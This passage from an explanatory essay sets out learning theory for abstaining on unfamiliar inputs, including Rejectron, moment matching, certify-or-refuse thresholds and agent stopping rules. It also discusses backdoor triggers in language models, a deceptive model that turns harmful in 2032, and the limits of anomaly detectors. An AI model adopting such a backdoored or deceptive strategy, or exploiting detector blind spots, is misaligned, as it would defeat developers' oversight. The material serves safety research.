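The second condition limits refusals on P because no limit on Q is possible. If every deployment input is unfamiliar, the system ought to refuse them all. However, the rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. Also, if the system refuses a share r of inputs from P, then refused inputs with a density ratio of at most κ make up at most κ · r of deployment inputs.

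Goldwasser and colleagues meet both conditions with an algorithm called Rejectron. It assumes that one function in a known class labels every input correctly.

1. Choose a function h from the class that labels every training input correctly.
2. Find another function c in the class that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment inputs as possible.
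3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on every input not yet refused.

For example, suppose the task is to learn which doses of a drug are safe, and each function in the class labels a single range of doses as safe. In the training data, doses from 20 to 40 mg were safe and doses of 10 and 60 mg were not. Step 1 might choose the range from 20 to 40 mg. If many deployment inputs are doses of 50 mg, step 2 will find a range that includes them and fits the training data equally well, such as 20 to 55 mg. The training data cannot show which range is right, so the system refuses doses between 40 and 55 mg.

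The error on Q stays low because the true function is one of the candidates in step 2. If that function disagreed with h on more than ε of the deployment inputs, the algorithm would not have stopped. The rejection rate on P stays low because h and c agree on every training input, so the system never refuses a training input. Each round refuses more than ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A refusal region built from so few simple functions is unlikely to cover much of P while missing every training input.

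The number of examples needed depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, d, which measures how rich it is. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For ranges of doses, d is 2. A range can include or exclude any two doses, but it can't include the lowest and highest of three doses and leave out the middle one. With probability 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*, where

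ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 2, a million training inputs and 95% confidence, the error on Q is at most 3.1% and the rejection rate at most 1.5%. Lowering the error bound to one in a million would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ labelled inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no method can do much better than √(d/n) on the error and rejection rates together. But a developer can trade one rate for the other. If the developer accepts a rejection rate of up to 10%, about 1.25 billion labelled inputs are enough for an error of one in a million on a given batch of deployment inputs.

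### Why the learner needs deployment inputs

A simpler rule, refusing every input whose label the training data do not determine, can refuse every deployment input even when P and Q are identical, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. For instance, if none of the training doses was safe, a narrow safe range could still lie between any two of them, so the rule would refuse every untested dose. Rejectron instead uses the unlabelled deployment inputs to refuse only regions that contain many of them and no training inputs.

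Choosing what to refuse after seeing the deployment inputs also protects against attackers. A system that fixes its refusals in advance will usually accept at least one input that it gets wrong, and an attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They filled half of one deployment set with near-copies of a few misclassified images, each with one pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, an existing method that abstains without looking at deployment inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this set, but only 0.8% on another set where half the letters were unfamiliar capitals. A simplified version of Rejectron, which trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, had low error on both sets while refusing few ordinary letters.

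The drawback is that the system needs a batch of deployment inputs before it can decide what to refuse. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could answer immediately and recheck its answers daily. That works if somebody can take a bad image down afterwards, but a later recheck doesn't help if an AI agent has already done something irreversible.

### Accepting or refusing a whole deployment set

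*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies a coarser form of abstention, in which the learner accepts or refuses the deployment distribution as a whole. If it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment must be at most ε. If the deployment distribution is the same as the training distribution, the learner must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

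The general method compares the *moments* of the training and deployment inputs, which are averages, variances, correlations and similar quantities up to some degree k. The learner refuses if any of them differ noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses it as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is about the same in training and in deployment. A polynomial close to the truth in training is therefore close in deployment too, provided that polynomials of this degree can approximate the true function well enough from above and below.

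With 1,000 input features and degree 4, the method has to compute about 42 billion moments. For some classes, no method is fast. Klivans and colleagues prove that for convex sets the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas ordinary learning, without a change of distribution, takes time exponential in roughly the square root of that number. Ignoring constants, 400 features would take about 10¹²⁰ steps, compared with about a million for ordinary learning.

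Every real deployment set differs at least slightly from the training set, and the learner is also allowed to refuse it for that reason. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) note in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that matching moments can make the learner refuse every input because of a tiny shift. PQ learning doesn't have this fault, but they add that its known algorithms relied on subroutines that take too long even for *halfspaces*, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. They solve both problems for several simple classes by removing outliers. However, their proofs require the training inputs to follow a known and convenient distribution, such as a bell curve or uniformly random bits, and ordinary text doesn't follow such a distribution.

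### A threshold that more data does not move

An operator who wants a useful system will limit how much it can refuse. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider an operator who requires that the system answer at least a share β of deployment inputs and that at most a share α of its answers be wrong. If the unsupported mass is u, nobody can certify both requirements when

u > 1 − (1 − α)β.

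The derivation is short. Supported inputs make up 1 − u of deployment. To answer a share β, the system may have to answer some unsupported inputs, at least β − (1 − u) of the total. In the worst case all of those answers are wrong, so the share of wrong answers is

(β − (1 − u)) / β = 1 − (1 − u)/β,

which exceeds α exactly when u is above the threshold.

With α = 1% and β = 90%, the threshold is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9%. At that threshold, supported inputs make up 89.1% of deployment, so a system that answers all of them must answer another 0.9% to reach 90%. If all those extra answers are wrong, they make up exactly 1% of its answers.

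| Wrong answers allowed (α) | Coverage required (β) | Largest unsupported mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.99% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 10.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 0.1001% |

When α is very small, the threshold is almost 1 − β, the share of inputs that the operator lets the system refuse. The system therefore has to refuse nearly every unsupported input.

The formula does not include sample size. Tests give identical results for a system that is right on every unsupported input and one that is wrong on all of them, as in Srivastava's two-model argument. The same is almost true for inputs that have a tiny but positive probability in testing.

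The threshold is tight only if the system makes no mistakes on supported inputs. If it gets 1% of those inputs wrong and cannot tell which, the limit in the first row falls from 10.9% to 10%, because those mistakes use up the whole error allowance. The system must also recognise which inputs are unsupported.

The rest of Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that density ratios have a known upper limit, which rules out unsupported inputs. Certification can still be hard under this assumption. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure certified the system in 583 when it had the exact density ratios and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certifications was false. The procedure also refused to certify a question-answering system on questions about news articles when the labelled data came from a different collection of questions.

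### Agents that stop partway

An AI agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The learner has records of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations in the deployment environment. For example, a developer of self-driving cars might have full data from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from a new city, which shows good driving without the steering commands. The agent may stop at any step. It must rarely stop in the training environment, and in deployment it must do about as well as the expert until it stops.

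Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of runs needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron instead judges whole runs. It keeps every *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that matches all the expert's recorded actions. The agent follows one of these policies, and the algorithm draws a small group of the others as *validators*. The agent stops the first time any validator would choose a different action.

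A small group is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose the expert's policy and 99 validators were all drawn at random from the same pool. The expert's policy would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of disagreeing with the agent before any validator did. So in at least 99% of runs, some validator would stop the agent at or before its first departure from the expert. The real expert is not a random draw, but Goel, Pei and Wang use a theorem from game theory to show that there is always a way of drawing validators that works about as well, on average, whichever policy in the pool is the expert's.

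For deterministic policies, longer runs require more data only if they increase the maximum possible loss per run. The bound on the agent's losses is multiplied by that maximum, so it is weak where a single run could be catastrophic. Language-model agents choose their actions partly at random, which makes learning harder. Reducing the permitted error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of labelled runs needed by about 100 for deterministic policies, and multiplies the proven minimum by 1,000 for random ones.

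In the basic version, losses count only until the agent stops. An agent could therefore create an unrecoverable situation, stop, and still meet the requirement. Goel, Pei and Wang also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the agent stops, and losses after that point count too. Both versions need records of the expert at work in the deployment environment, and such records can't be collected in advance for a future year such as 2032.

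### From simple classifiers to language models

We can reasonably assume that safe doses form a range, but a developer who wants to know which inputs make a language model cause harm has no similar assumption to start from. A class of functions rich enough to describe a large neural network's behaviour would probably have an enormous VC dimension. If that dimension were a billion, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula would require about 10¹⁴ labelled inputs to keep the error on Q below 10%.

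The labels would also contain mistakes, because they come from human or AI judges. If even the best function in the class disagrees with the labels on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee that the error on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). If η is one in a million, this limit is about one in 2,800.

Rejectron is also impractical for neural networks. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that it handles only two labels, has no protection against overfitting, and copies each training input about as many times as there are training inputs, so a training set of a million would mean processing about 10¹² examples every round. Their adaptation trains new networks to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on recent inputs. If the new networks disagree with it far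 more on recent inputs than similarly trained networks do on fresh inputs from the original distribution, the shift is probably harmful. This test can detect a shift from as few as ten inputs, but it does not bound the error on the inputs the system accepts.

A narrow assumption about the failure can keep the VC dimension of the class low. Suppose a developer assumes that a model can misbehave only when an input contains one particular password of 32 letters and digits. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible passwords, and a class of N functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, which is about 190 here. If no test has produced a failure, h can be the function that labels every input safe. Rejectron would look for 32-character strings that appear in more than a fraction ε of recent inputs but in none of the tested ones, and refuse inputs that contain them. It could block a leaked password that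 nobody had guessed, and the developer could then test the model on that password.

But the system would still accept the password until enough people had used it. If ε is one in a million, a batch of a billion inputs could contain 1,000 harmful ones that the system accepts. That may be tolerable if the harm is insecure code, but not if it is a catastrophe. The system would also refuse harmless strings that had just become common, such as a link to a new website.

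This method would probably not catch the 2032 model. The trigger is the model's own conclusion about the date, and a genuine article from 2032 may contain no string that distinguishes it from a forgery. If the developer has already tested forged articles with the right date and the model behaved well, the date will not count as new.

### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

A test for unfamiliar inputs cannot catch a trigger that looks ordinary. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes instead checking how the model produced its output. This check could flag an ordinary-looking input that the model processed in an unusual way, without flagging strange inputs that it processed as usual.

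The developer would first collect inputs on which the model is known to behave well, then explain that behaviour in terms of the model's weights. On each new input, a detector would check whether the same explanation accounts for the output. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the cameras usually show a diamond because it is still there. If somebody has tampered with the cameras, they show the same picture for a different reason. ARC hopes that the detector could catch a deceptive model in the same way, because the variation in the model's answers would be caused by its beliefs about the facts during training, but by its strategy when it turns harmful.

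The developer would not have to produce the trigger or assign it a probability, because the detector runs on the trigger when it arrives in deployment. If someone published the factors of RSA-2048, the detector would check the model's response to the first input that contained them. Matolcsi accepts in a footnote that relying entirely on anomaly detection "doesn't have this particular problem". Similarly, ARC expects recognising a backdoor attack when the input is available to be "radically easier" than finding a hidden backdoor without it.

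Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also objects that a detector may flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. Suppose a robber uses a swarm of tiny robots to grab a diamond, and the AI system guarding it builds its own swarm and saves it. The diamond is still there, but arguably not for the usual reason. Others at ARC expected only outlandish events to cause such false alarms, but Matolcsi thought a slightly different drill might be enough. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary inputs would produce a million false alarms per billion of them.

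A deceptive model may also have the same reason for behaving well in training and betraying its developers in deployment, if it always takes whatever action best helps it gain power. A narrow definition of the model's "usual" reason would catch the betrayal but cause more false alarms, and a broad one might miss it. Matolcsi doubts that a suitable definition necessarily exists, and adds that nobody at ARC knew what a working algorithm would look like.

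ARC also considered an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the detector has to detect, without running the slow model, when a faster model would give a different answer. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this too. A strong chess program often picks the same move as an exhaustive search of every possible game, but it is hard to see how to match parts of one computation to parts of the other.

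In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple detectors that use a model's internal values to flag test inputs that differ from the training data. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The three researchers think such techniques may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. Matolcsi is more hopeful about anomaly detection than about low probability estimation, but as one safety method among several rather than a solution for the worst case.

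### What a refusal costs

Every method of abstention needs something safe to happen after a refusal. A chatbot can decline a question, and a medical system can pass a scan to a doctor. Kalai and Kanade include this in the calculation by giving each error a cost of 1 and each refusal a fixed cost c. Their algorithm chooses refusals to minimise the worst total cost that is consistent with the training data. Its expected cost per input is at most

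c · τ + 2d · log₂(3n) / n,

where τ is the total variation distance between training and deployment. With d = 2 and a million training inputs, the last term is less than 0.0001. If τ is 10% and a refusal costs a hundredth as much as an error, the bound is about 0.001. If a refusal costs half as much as an error, it is about 0.05, and collecting more training data from the same distribution would hardly lower it.

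Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may refuse some groups more often because they are missing from its training data, and that developers may use refusals as an excuse not to collect better data.

Stopping is dangerous in some settings. ARC suggests that a developer could shut down a model that a detector flags as deceptive and retrain it on the input that revealed the deception, but concedes that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations. In those situations, an operator needs β to be very close to 100%. If at most one input in a million may go unanswered and at most one answer in a million may be wrong, Liu and colleagues' threshold allows an unsupported mass of only about two in a million.
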